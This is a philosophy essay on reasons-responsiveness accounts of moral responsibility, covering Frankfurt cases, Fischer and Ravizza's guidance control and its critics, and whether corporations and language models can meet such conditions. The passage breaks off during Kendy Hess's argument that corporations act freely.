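# Reasons-Responsiveness and the Moral Responsibility of Corporations and AI Systems

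## Responsibility, control, and the two kinds of agent in question

Reasons-responsiveness theories hold that an agent is morally responsible for an act when the act comes from a process that can recognise moral reasons and react to them. A moral reason is a fact that counts morally for or against an act, such as the fact that it will hurt someone. Philosophers developed these theories with adult human beings in mind. Some have since used them to argue that a corporation can be responsible in its own right. More recently, the debate has extended to AI systems, which can discuss moral reasons at length and often change their answers when a user objects.

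Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for what one has done. In everyday speech, "responsibility" can also mean a duty, as when we say that a rich country has a responsibility to help a poor one, or mere causation, as when a frost is responsible for a burst pipe. People often cause harm without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect.

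Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is just asking where punishment or reward would work as a motive. By that test, a dog in obedience training seems to qualify as responsible, as does any machine that its makers can adjust by reward. R. Jay Wallace objected in 1994 that blame is directed at someone for a wrong they have done, whereas a policy of blaming whenever it is useful has no necessary connection to who did wrong. In odd cases, such a policy could even recommend blaming someone whom everybody knows to be innocent. If responsibility depends on whether blame is fitting, then whether an agent has earned blame is a separate question from whether blame would improve it.

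Blame can also be inappropriate either because an agent has an excuse or because the agent is exempt, in Gary Watson's term. Someone who steps on your foot because the bus lurched has an excuse. They are the sort of agent one can blame, but they showed you no ill will. A toddler who does it on purpose is exempt, since nobody can reasonably demand better of a toddler yet. P. F. Strawson, whose essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) influenced much of this discussion, thought that we regard exempt agents as things to be "managed or handled or cured or trained".

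### The control condition and the knowledge condition

Most philosophers set two conditions on responsibility for an act. The control condition requires that the agent had the right kind of control over the act. The epistemic, or knowledge, condition requires that the agent was suitably aware of what they were doing.

The first question is what an agent must know to be morally responsible. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of John, who presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems not to be to blame. Four kinds of awareness seem relevant: awareness of the act, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and some alternative to it. Philosophers dispute each of them. For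 instance, some think John must believe he is doing wrong to be blameworthy, while others think it is enough that he knows he will hurt Mary.

Ignorance does not always excuse, because people can be to blame for being ignorant. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, Chandra Sripada compares two doctors who give a patient the wrong type of blood. The first did not check the patient's chart because she wanted to get to her golf game. The second checked the chart, but it was wrong because of a rare laboratory mistake. Only the first doctor is plausibly to blame, though both believed they were giving the right blood.

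People who plead "I couldn't help it" are claiming that they lacked control. *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch in the cafeteria. We would ordinarily blame Kurt, but we would hesitate if we learned that a bully had forced him to do it or that someone had brainwashed him. Kurt knew whose lunch it was, so our hesitation is about his control, not his knowledge.

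Most philosophers treat knowledge and control as separate conditions of moral responsibility, though a minority count knowledge as part of control. The separation is a little awkward for reasons-responsiveness theories. These are theories of control, but half of what they require, recognising reasons, seems much like knowing something.

### From the ability to do otherwise to responsiveness

The traditional view is that the control required for moral responsibility is the ability to do otherwise. Under the bully's threat, Kurt had no other option, or no reasonable one, and that seems to be why he is not to blame.

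This answer faces a problem if determinism is true, that is, if the distant past and the laws of nature together make everything that happens later inevitable. Only one future would then be possible, and no one could ever do anything other than what they do. If responsibility also requires the ability to do otherwise, nobody is responsible for anything. Peter van Inwagen and others made this worry more precise in the Consequence Argument. No one has power over the remote past, the laws of nature, or the fact that these together entail what we do now, so no one has power over what we do now. This pattern of inference looks sound in ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) illustrates it with a poker player who holds two pairs. He has no power over his opponent's straight flush, or over the rule that a straight flush beats two pairs, so he has no power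 over the fact that her hand beats his.

Compatibilists, who think that free will and determinism can both be real, first tried to resolve this by reinterpreting "could have done otherwise". They proposed that it means only that the person would have done otherwise if they had wanted to, which can be true even in a deterministic world. The proposal failed on cases like Danielle's. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a choice between a black puppy and a blond one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to. But she could not want to, so she was not able to pick it up in any sense that matters.

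In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Harry Frankfurt (1969) denied that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. He imagined that Jones has decided, for his own reasons, to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Frankfurt considered several versions of Jones. A pig-headed Jones ignores the threat. A terrified Jones forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone. A reasonable Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt excuses only the terrified Jones. The reasonable Jones is still responsible because the threat is not why he acted.

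One can reply that the reasonable Jones could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt built a case to block that reply. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and will go to great lengths to bring it about, but he would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and intervenes only if he sees that Jones will decide against the action. He would then make Jones decide and act as he wishes. Frankfurt lets the reader choose whichever method would truly remove the alternative, such as a threat, a potion, hypnosis, or direct interference with the nerve cells of Jones's brain. Jones decides on his own to perform the action and does so, and Black never intervenes.

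Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Black's readiness to intervene played no part in producing the action. Frankfurt noted that a machine or natural forces could play Black's role. He proposed replacing the old principle with a weaker one: a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

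Philosophers have argued about the case ever since, often about how Black knows when to step in. Frankfurt suggested in a footnote that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other way. If the twitch or its absence guarantees the decision, prior causes have already settled what Jones will do, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will refuse to call him responsible. If it is only a good indication, Jones may still decide the other way, so the case has not removed his alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out another reply, the "flicker of freedom" response, which holds that Jones could at least have given a different sign. That is true, but it would be odd to base his responsibility on a twitch he does not choose.

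The dispute also does not divide neatly between compatibilists and incompatibilists. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, a self-described compatibilist calls Frankfurt's strategy a bad way to defend compatibilism. The dispute remains unresolved. Frankfurt wrote in 2006 that his main point had been the difference between making an act unavoidable and bringing it about.

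Reasons-responsiveness theorists took up that point. If responsibility depends on what actually produced the act, we need a way to tell the right sort of cause from the wrong sort, and hypnosis suggests one. Someone acting on a hypnotist's command would do the same thing whatever the reasons against it, whereas some reasons would usually have stopped an ordinary thief. So the test is what would have happened if the reasons had been different. Sripada's survey of addiction research illustrates the test in a disputed case. People with addictions commonly refrain from taking drugs when a police officer is beside them or when an experimenter offers them a modest sum to abstain, although philosophers long described them as victims of irresistible desire. Their drug-taking does respond to some reasons, whatever else is wrong with their control over it.

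John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known version of the theory in 1998. It centers on guidance control, which roughly means acting from a mechanism that is one's own and suitably responsive to reasons. They accepted Frankfurt's conclusion that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise, but the general idea that responsibility depends on responsiveness to reasons would survive if his argument failed. Susan Wolf, who also ties responsibility to moral reasons, holds that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise does not.

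### Corporations and language models

A corporate agent is an organised group that we treat as having beliefs, goals and actions that are not simply those of its members. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts anything as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the capacity to act on both together. A firm can meet these conditions through its records and forecasts, its targets, and the employees who carry out its decisions. List argues that we should take this literally because economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, much as physicists cannot do without gravity. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent because they have no goals as a group, and even workers who strike together are, on List's view, individuals acting jointly. Members of a group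 agent may disagree, and in extreme cases the group can hold a position that none of them holds. Being an agent in this sense is not enough to make a corporation a *moral* agent.

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers first train the model to predict the next word or word-fragment in enormous amounts of text, adjusting the weights after each attempt to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and on scored samples of its own answers, which teaches it to follow instructions and standards of conduct. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. When a user supplies a text, the prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that fragment added.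 Because of the sampling, the same prompt can yield different answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have recently made significant gains by letting systems use more computing power on intermediate steps before the final answer. If developers connect the model to other software, some of its output consists of commands, which can send a message or delete a file.

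Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, thinks this description already counts against responsibility. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), he argues that a random draw from a set of probabilities is not a choice, and that a model's words have meaning only for the people who read them. He is surely right that randomness adds no control. But a lack of randomness need not remove control, if Frankfurt was right to focus on what produces an act rather than whether it was avoidable. Keshet also describes training as next-word prediction, with sampling only afterwards, whereas fine-tuning often uses answers that the model has sampled. His case therefore has to rest on the claim about meaning.

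Philosophers have begun to study corporations and AI systems together because people make both, as at *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, the Institute for Ethics in AI's Oxford workshop in July 2025. List points out, however, that a corporation consists of human beings, whereas people usually only design an AI system and set it running. A corporation can therefore use its members' understanding of right and wrong, if it has some way of doing so, but an AI model has no members whose understanding it could use.

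Still, the same two questions apply to corporations and language models. Does the process that produced an act recognise moral reasons and react to them, so that different moral reasons would have led to a different act? And does that process belong to the corporation or model itself? A sceptic may grant that the system's conduct fits the reasons but deny that the system acted *for* them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports this distinction as one of the main grounds for refusing to count current AI systems as moral agents. Whether anyone can wrong a corporation or a model is a separate question about moral status, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes clear.

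Legal liability is separate too. Courts decide who must pay or go to prison, and their answer can differ from the moral one in either direction. If a mild provocation drives an emotionally disturbed man to kill, criminal law measures him against a reasonable person and convicts him of murder, even if a moral judge would make allowance for his state. In other cases the law assigns too little blame. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, yet after long legal proceedings no one bore legal responsibility to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap and would close it by holding the company itself responsible. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List extends this to corporate liability in civil and even criminal law.

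For AI systems in high-stakes uses, List proposes that regulators require either that the system itself be a moral agent or that someone else take over the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that the second arrangement can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only where there are independent grounds for holding the group in question responsible. The objection seems right about blame. A company that has signed a promise to pay for any harm its software causes owes the money, but the promise doesn't settle whether the company, the software or nobody was to blame.

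## Guidance control: recognising reasons and reacting to them

Fischer and Ravizza's theory in *Responsibility and Control* rests on a distinction between two kinds of control. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer 2010) illustrates it with a faulty car. A driver wants to turn right, so he turns the wheel and guides the car round the corner. Unknown to him, the steering has a fault that would have made the car veer right in exactly the same way if he had tried to go anywhere else. Since he never tried, the fault made no difference. The driver lacks what Fischer calls *regulative control*, the power to steer the car one way or another. But he does guide the car to the right, and Fischer calls this *guidance control*. He would not have had it if the car had turned right because he sneezed and jerked the wheel.

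A critic can point out that the driver could still have decided or tried to turn left. In Frankfurt's case, Jones lacks even those options and still seems responsible, so Fischer concludes that guidance control is all the control that responsibility requires. He accepts that determinism might rule out responsibility in some way other than by taking away our options, and argues separately that it does not.

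On the 1998 theory, an agent has guidance control of an act if and only if the act comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and moderately responsive to reasons. The theory requires ownership because a hypnotist or neurosurgeon could secretly install a mechanism that responds to reasons very well, and Fischer does not think the victim would then be in control. Most of the theory's detail concerns moderate responsiveness.

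### Between too strong and too weak

A reason is sufficient if it is good enough to settle what the agent should do. An agent is strongly responsive if, whenever there is sufficient reason not to do something, she sees it and refrains. Responsibility cannot require strong responsiveness, because then nobody could be responsible for knowingly doing wrong. A thief who sees that she has sufficient reason not to steal, and steals anyway, is not strongly responsive, but she is clearly responsible for the theft.

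Weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the agent would see a sufficient reason and act on it. People who are hardly in touch with reality can meet this requirement. The philosopher Michael McKenna imagines Edwina, who helps Edward and would have held back only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap. Adding more situations does not solve the problem if they are all like that one. Edwina's responses would be just as perverse if she would also have held back because Edward smelled of garlic or had just been singing a Beatles song.

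So Fischer and Ravizza (1998) look for something in between in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the chapter that sets out their mature theory. They divide responsiveness into receptivity, which is recognising reasons, and reactivity, which is choosing and acting on those reasons. They set a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Matilda, who is waltzing and loving it, to show that someone can recognise a reason without acting on it. She would stop for $1,000 or more, because she needs the money. She would not stop if she heard that her mother had been hurt in an accident, though she would know that she ought to. She is therefore receptive but not reactive to the news about her mother. The theory still counts her as responsible for continuing to dance, because she responds sensibly to plenty of other reasons.

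### The clauses, and the price of a concert ticket

A moderately responsive mechanism has to be regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral reasons, and at least weakly reactive to reasons, which need not be moral ones. Both tests work by imagining scenarios other than the actual one. Four things can be true of such a scenario:

1. The agent has sufficient reason not to do what they actually did.
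2. The act, whatever it is, comes from the same kind of mechanism as the actual act.
3. The agent sees that the reason is sufficient.
4. The agent acts on that reason, and so does something else.

A mechanism is weakly reactive if all four conditions hold in at least one possible scenario. It is regularly receptive if the first three hold in a set of scenarios that together form an understandable pattern.

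Todd and Tognazzini (2008) illustrate the clauses with a concert ticket in *A Problem for Guidance Control*. You pay $50 to hear the Los Angeles Philharmonic. Suppose the ticket had cost $5 million and you had thought about it in the same sort of way. You would have seen that the price was a sufficient reason not to buy, so the first three clauses hold. Presumably you would also have kept your money for that reason, in which case the fourth holds too and your mechanism is weakly reactive.

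Suppose also that if the ticket had cost $6 million, you would not have seen the price as a sufficient reason not to buy it. This is different from seeing that the price is absurd and recklessly paying it anyway. Why would anyone recognise that $5 million is too much but not that $6 million is? Todd and Tognazzini say that unless you have an explanation that makes sense of this, we should conclude that you are not responsible for buying the ticket.

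How you would have responded to a price of $6 million is evidence about how you decided to buy the ticket at $50. If you would have recognised a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy, but not a price of $6 million, you were probably not weighing the price in any normal sense when you bought the ticket, even though the result looked normal. The pattern would make sense, though, if you had that kind of money and believed that the orchestra gave everything above $5.5 million to a children's hospital.

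Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interview after the event, in which the agent must be able to tell such a story, though it need never actually do so. According to McKenna, they mean the interviewer to be an idealised third party who is sane and reasonable, so a pattern that makes sense only to the agent is not enough. The pattern need not be perfect, since, as Fischer and Ravizza remark, everyone makes some mistakes. They leave it to judgement how much regularity to require, which is sensible as far as it goes but gives the interviewer a good deal of discretion.

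The receptivity clause requires an agent to recognise moral reasons, but the reactivity clause does not require the agent to act on them. An agent who recognised prices and risks in a flawless pattern, but never recognised that hurting someone counts against an act, would fail the receptivity clause. An agent who recognised moral reasons clearly but changed course only for money could satisfy both clauses. A company could therefore be as responsive as the theory requires even if its managers recorded a danger to customers in their minutes and withdrew the product only when lawsuits made it expensive.

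### Testing the mechanism or testing the agent

Frankfurt's case makes it difficult to ask whether the *agent* responds to reasons, though that would be the more natural question. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo, and Jerry Garcia, in Black's role, stands ready to make him continue. If Jimi Hendrix had walked in and asked for the guitar, Frank would normally have put the banjo down to please him. With Garcia standing by, he would have gone on playing. So Frank as a whole, in his actual circumstances, would not respond to Hendrix's request.

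Fischer's solution is to test only the part of Frank that actually produced the playing. We hold fixed the ordinary practical reasoning that led him to play, suppose that nothing interferes with it, and ask what he would have done if Hendrix had come in. He would have picked up the guitar. Scenarios in which Garcia steps in do not count against Frank, because something else then produces the playing. By "mechanism" Fischer means roughly the way the act came about, not a device in the head.

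*Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* raises the question of why these imaginary scenarios should matter. If responsibility depends only on the actual sequence of events, as Frankfurt's followers hold, then what Frank would have done for Hendrix looks irrelevant. Fischer answers that the scenarios tell us about a property of the actual mechanism. A lump of sugar that never touches water is still soluble, and we describe its solubility by saying what would happen if it got wet. The paper sketches a compatible reply, drawn from David Lewis's account of causal explanation, on which facts about responsiveness help to explain an act by giving information about its causal history. In 2016, Carolina Sartorio proposed dropping mechanisms and basing responsibility on the causes of the act alone. On her view those causes include absences, so Hendrix's *not* asking for the guitar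 is one of the causes of Frank's playing the banjo.

It is harder to say when the same mechanism is operating. Every clause in the theory depends on this, but Fischer and Ravizza give no general test. Fischer assumes that we have intuitions at least about the clear cases. For example, ordinary deliberation and direct electrical stimulation of the brain are plainly different mechanisms. It is less clear whether deliberating while angry is the same mechanism as deliberating while calm. A man's good sense when calm counts as evidence of what he could have done in a rage only if the mechanism is the same.

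Carl Ginet suggested avoiding the problem by asking again whether the agent is responsive to reasons, a proposal that Fischer (2006) reports and answers in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*. Ginet thought that Frankfurt's case had never shown the agent to be unresponsive. On his view, we should take Jones with all the dispositions he had when he acted and ask how he would have responded to other reasons. Jones would respond differently after Black tampered with his brain, but that has no bearing on how responsive he was when he acted. Fischer liked the suggestion but doubted that it would make the problem easier. We would still have to say which changes leave us with "the agent as he actually was" and which give us somebody else in the relevant sense, and that seems to be the same question again.

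McKenna has also come to defend an agent-based version, on which the responsiveness belongs to the person, while still keeping Frankfurt's conclusion. This version has the advantage that people are the ones we blame, and the ones who see reasons and act on them. The mechanism-based version has the advantage of making explicit which part of the situation to hold fixed. Both seem to need a judgement about sameness. McKenna once hoped to settle sameness of mechanism by looking at how morally competent people interpret one another's acts, for instance as showing good will or ill will.

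Familiarity with human beings helps us somewhat in deciding what to hold fixed when we apply the theory to them. It helps much less with a company that decides one matter by committee and the next on the chief executive's word, or with a language model that runs under two different sets of instructions. In those cases, anyone applying the theory can easily hold fixed whatever gives the desired answer.

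### Is reactivity "all of a piece"?

On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a mechanism must recognise reasons across a whole pattern of scenarios but need react to them in only one. They defend this difference by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. They make no such claim about receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons.

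The claim that reactivity is all of a piece matters because of determinism. Suppose that the thief lives in a deterministic world and steals although she sees that it is wrong. Given the same past and the same laws of nature, she steals every time. So we cannot show that she was able to react to the wrongness of stealing by finding a scenario exactly like the real one in which she does. We can show that she would have reacted to something else, such as a police officer in the doorway. If reactivity is all of a piece, it follows that she was also able to react to the wrongness.

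According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKenna and Paul Russell find it ironic that we blame the thief for ignoring one reason but establish that she had control by showing that she would have heeded a different one. This alone does not refute the account, since we often learn what someone can do from what they do in other circumstances. A man who lifts one heavy box can probably lift another of the same weight. But the inference gets weaker as the two reasons become less alike. Haji and McKenna would reduce the difference by keeping the reason that the agent ignored and varying the beliefs that surround it. For example, we might ask whether the thief would have cared about the wrong if she had known that the owner was poor.

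The most difficult case for the claim comes from Alfred Mele. Fred's agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, despite everything his family has tried, and he misses his daughter's wedding because of it. He fears raging fires even more, so if his house had been on fire that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. There is therefore a possible scenario in which Fred sees a sufficient reason to go out and goes out for that reason. The theory requires only one such scenario, so it implies that Fred is responsible for staying at home. Mele thought this plainly wrong, assuming that Fred is not to blame for his phobia.

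Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accepted the result and tried to make it more plausible. They said that being responsible for something does not entail being blameworthy for it, since one can be responsible for a morally neutral act. They would not blame Fred, but they wanted to distinguish him from someone whose urges are irresistible and from someone whose movements a manipulator controls like a marionette's. Fred's urge is very strong but resistible. They suggested that the size of the incentive he needs could help to shape a separate theory of blameworthiness.

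Fred surely differs from a marionette, but the reply seems to put the difference in the wrong place. Missing your daughter's wedding is not morally neutral like choosing one shirt over another, and we would blame most fathers who did it without a good excuse. Fred escapes blame because going out was so hard for him. That is a fact about his control over staying in, so a theory of control ought to account for it rather than leave it to another theory.

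Fischer later conceded in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that he could accept Mele's suggestion of a stronger reactivity condition, which he described in terms of "spheres of responsiveness". An agent who reacts only in the outer spheres, where it takes something like a fire to make him act differently, might not be responsive enough to be responsible. Fischer did not say where the border of sufficient responsiveness lies, and admitted that it might be hard to draw. By 2010 he acknowledged that many thoughtful philosophers had found the all-of-a-piece claim hard to accept, and said he could give it up if necessary while keeping his main conclusions.

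One of Fischer and Ravizza's own examples shows how closely this dispute is tied to the problem of sameness. Brown is addicted to Plezu, an imaginary and very pleasurable drug. Suppose he would refrain only if he had some especially strong reason, which would give him considerably more energy or focus. Fischer and Ravizza deny that this shows a mechanism that reacts to strong reasons but not to weaker ones, because they think the extra energy means that a different mechanism has taken over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports McKenna's objection that we could just as well say that a single mechanism reacts only to reasons of a certain strength. The case of Fred strengthens this objection, since a raging fire presumably gives him a good deal of extra energy too, yet Fischer and Ravizza treat his mechanism as the same one.

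Ishtiyaque Haji's version of the theory holds fixed the desire that actually leads to the act, together with the agent's scheme of values. He counts a desire as the same only if it has the same motivational base, meaning whatever strengthens or weakens it. An addict's desire for a drug has such an enormous motivational base that it might give way only to something like the fear of immediate death, so Haji can conclude that the addict is not responsive enough to act freely. The same reasoning would presumably excuse Fred. It also gives up the idea that one reaction proves a general capacity, but that seems worth doing.

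### Tony, who cannot see your pain

Todd and Tognazzini mainly target the other half of responsiveness, recognising reasons. In their example, Tony slaps you across the face to amuse a friend. Your pain is a reason not to slap you, but there is no possible scenario in which Tony's actual kind of mechanism operates and he recognises this reason. He does recognise that everyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, and in some possible scenarios he refrains from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her.

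Tony seems to satisfy the theory. He recognises moral reasons over a very wide range, and the theory does not require a perfect pattern. He is weakly reactive because of what he does for Jessica, and we can suppose that the mechanism is his own. So he has guidance control of slapping you. Todd and Tognazzini think he is still not responsible, because it is unfair to blame someone for ignoring a reason he had no way of recognising.

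Fischer and Ravizza might reply that Tony's pattern is too odd to be understandable, like that of the ticket buyer who balks at $5 million and not at $6 million. His mechanism would then not be regularly receptive, and he would not be responsible for slapping you. But this verdict is about the mechanism, so it applies whenever that mechanism is at work. Tony would then not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, though he sees perfectly well why he shouldn't. The theory therefore gives the wrong verdict on his slapping you if the pattern is understandable, and on his slapping Jessica if it isn't.

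Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. One is to say that receptivity, like reactivity, is all of a piece, so that anyone who can recognise some sufficient reasons can recognise them all. A case like Tony's would then be impossible. But the theory would rely even more on the sort of claim its critics like least, and the claim is less believable for receptivity than for reactivity, because people do seem able to recognise some sufficient reasons and not others.

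An attractive, more modest repair is to treat the capacity as general only within a type of reason. If you can see that one person's pain counts against hurting them, you can see that anyone's does. Similarly, if a friend admitted that he was wrong to break a promise to Jim, then broke one to Jill and said he couldn't see what was wrong with that, we would think that he was being obstinate or had never understood what was wrong with breaking the first. But we can rebuild the counterexample with a whole type of reason. Suppose Tony cannot see anyone's pain as a reason but is sensitive to every other type of reason, and pain is the only reason for him to hold back. His mechanism still looks regular enough to count as reasons-responsive, even though he cannot recognise the only reason against what he is doing.

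The repair they prefer requires the mechanism to be receptive to the actual reason, as well as regularly receptive and weakly reactive. This means there must be some scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognises it. Tony fails this condition when he slaps you and meets it when he slaps Jessica, which is the correct result.

Todd and Tognazzini don't mention any drawbacks of the added clause, but it has at least two. One is that it excuses people more the deeper their blindness goes. A man who can no longer see that the suffering of foreigners matters would not be responsible for ignoring it, while one who merely cares too little would be. Todd and Tognazzini try to keep this issue out of their example by stipulating that Tony acts on no reprehensible reason and only wants to amuse his friend. But many readers will think that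 amusing a friend is a reprehensible reason to slap someone.

The other problem is that the clause is vague about which scenarios count. The mechanism and the reason must stay the same, but it is unclear whether Tony may have had a long talk with you first. If a talk would lead him to recognise your pain as a reason, then in one sense he could have recognised it, but in another sense, on the day, he could not. The clause is still worth having, because without it an agent can count as responsible for an act solely because it behaves well in unrelated situations. It also fits with the proposal, on the reactive side, to keep fixed the reason that the agent ignored.

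### Wolf: praise without alternatives, blame only with them

On Wolf's Reason View, a responsible agent is one who can do the right thing for the right reasons, or in her phrase, act in accordance with "the True and the Good". *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* (Fischer and Ravizza 1992), a review of Wolf's book, describes how she reaches this position by rejecting two others. The first holds that acting from values that are truly your own is enough for responsibility. Wolf objects that a horribly deprived childhood can leave someone with a complete set of values that are certainly their own, yet we may still doubt that they deserve blame for acting on them. The second requires a self that nothing outside it has determined. Wolf argues that such a self would differ from a merely reasonable person in being able to act against every reason there is, and she sees no reason why anyone should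 want that ability.

Wolf therefore treats praise and blame differently. Suppose a woman sees a child drowning, is psychologically incapable of walking past, and swims out to save the child. Her inability to do otherwise does not make her less praiseworthy, and she would not be freer if she could also leave the child to drown. Now suppose someone else is psychologically incapable of doing anything but walking past. Because he cannot act as reason requires, Wolf thinks it would be unreasonable to blame him.

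Wolf holds that blame requires the ability to do otherwise, so she faces the argument that determinism leaves nobody with that ability. She replies that she means a psychological ability. Even if physics fixes every particle's movement, she argues, it does not follow that a person's psychology fixes what they will do, and she sees no evidence that it does.

Fischer and Ravizza reject the asymmetry. They think it loses its plausibility once one considers a fuller set of examples, including Frankfurt's case. If Jones shoots someone in that case, most people would blame him, although he could not have avoided it. Guidance control also needs no special rule for praise. The woman on the beach passes the ordinary test, since she would have stayed on the sand if a lifeguard had already been holding the child.

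Wolf is still right to excuse the man who cannot help walking past. Black stands outside the process that led Jones to shoot, whereas the obstacle for the man on the beach is part of the process that led him to walk on. If he could never recognise a reason of the kind he faced, he is like Tony, and the added clause about the actual reason excuses him. If he recognises the reason but cannot be moved by it, he is like Fred, and a stronger reactivity condition excuses him. So the repaired theory can keep most of what is convincing in Wolf's view of blame without requiring that Jones could have done otherwise.

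### A checklist for any candidate agent

We can apply the clauses to a person, a firm or a machine because they do not refer to brains or human beings. They apply to one act at a time. An agent that satisfies them has met the control condition for that act, but what the agent knew when it acted is a separate question.

1. Name the kind of process that produced the act, and keep it the same in every imagined scenario. Leave out scenarios in which something else would have taken over.
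2. The process has to be the agent's own.
3. There are scenarios in which that process runs, there is sufficient reason against the act, and the agent recognises it. A sane outsider could make sense of which reasons the agent catches and which it misses.
4. Some of the reasons that the agent recognises are moral ones.
5. In at least one of those scenarios the agent does something else for that reason. After Fred, it is also worth asking how drastic the reason has to be.
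6. The agent could have recognised the particular reason that counted against this act. This is the clause that Todd and Tognazzini added.

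## How a corporation can respond to moral reasons

A company sees, decides and acts only through people, so "the company recognised a danger" may just mean that some of its managers did. If so, the conditions for guidance control could apply only to the managers. Philosophers who think a corporation can be responsible in its own right often begin with cases where this reading gives the wrong answer.

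### A decision that no director supports

List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, imagines a board that has to decide whether its firm should install a new safety device. The directors agree that the firm should install it (S) if and only if three things are true: the danger is serious (P), the device is effective (Q), and the firm can bear the cost (R). Majorities accept P, Q and R, yet every director rejects S. Three directors are enough to produce this result:

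| | Is the danger serious? (P) | Is the device effective? (Q) | Is the cost bearable? (R) | Install it? (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| In favour | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Each of the three directors rejects a different premise and accepts the other two, so P, Q and R all pass by two votes to one. But rejecting one premise is enough to reject S, so S would fail by three votes to none.

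List supposes that the board votes only on the premises and accepts whatever conclusion follows. The firm therefore installs the device, although every director thinks it should not.

With only two premises, the directors could not all have disagreed with the firm. If each premise passes by a majority, fewer than half the directors reject the first and fewer than half reject the second, so at least one director accepts both. A majority can still reject the conclusion, as in an example from Philip Pettit's *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, which draws on the theory of group agency he developed with List. A accepts *p* but not *q*, C accepts *q* but not *p*, and B accepts both. So *p* and *q* each pass by two to one, while "*p* and *q*" fails by two to one.

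The board could have avoided the oddity by voting on S directly. But its minutes would then record that the danger is serious, that the device works, that the firm can afford it, that these facts are enough to justify installing it, and that the firm will not install it. If an employee asked why not, the board could give no answer consistent with the minutes. Pettit thinks an organisation has to avoid such inconsistency if it wants others to do business with it. Its members must check each vote against what they have already accepted and, when the two conflict, give up either a premise or the conclusion.

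List notes that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Roughly, if a rule gives every member an equal say and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question, it cannot guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions for every combination of consistent views the members might hold.

The example bears on reasons-responsiveness because the firm would have decided differently if the relevant facts had been different. If the danger had been trivial, directors B and C would presumably have noticed, P would have failed, and the firm would not have installed the device. The same goes for a device that did not work or cost far too much. So the firm's decision varies with each of the reasons for it. The directors' opinions about S do not change with the decision, since all three say No when the danger is serious and would also say No if it were trivial.

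A sceptic can reply that the directors' opinions about P, Q and R, together with the rule for combining them, explain everything. That is true, and List can accept it. He holds that what a firm thinks depends on its members, but in a complicated way, so we cannot infer the firm's opinion on a question from its members' opinions on the same question. The example therefore refutes the simple translation, but a more complicated one may still be possible. The gap between firm and directors also depends on the procedure. A board that voted only on conclusions would never disagree with the majority of its directors, but it would be a poorer candidate for responsiveness, because its procedure would not connect its decisions with any reasons beyond those that each director happened to have in mind.

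### A point of view that belongs to the company

Kendy Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, relies on ordinary company life more than on voting puzzles. She is answering the objection that corporations are puppets of outside forces, and her argument runs roughly like this:

1. A corporation has commitments about how things are, what to pursue and how to act. These do for the corporation what beliefs, desires and intentions do for a person.
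2. The commitments fit together into a point of view from which the corporation can reason about what to do.
3. That point of view is the corporation's own, and we cannot reduce it to the views of its members.
4. When members do their jobs in line with it, the corporation acts, and the act comes from the corporation's own reasons-responsive mechanism.
5. Whatever acts from its own reasons-responsive mechanism acts freely and is morally responsible for what it does.

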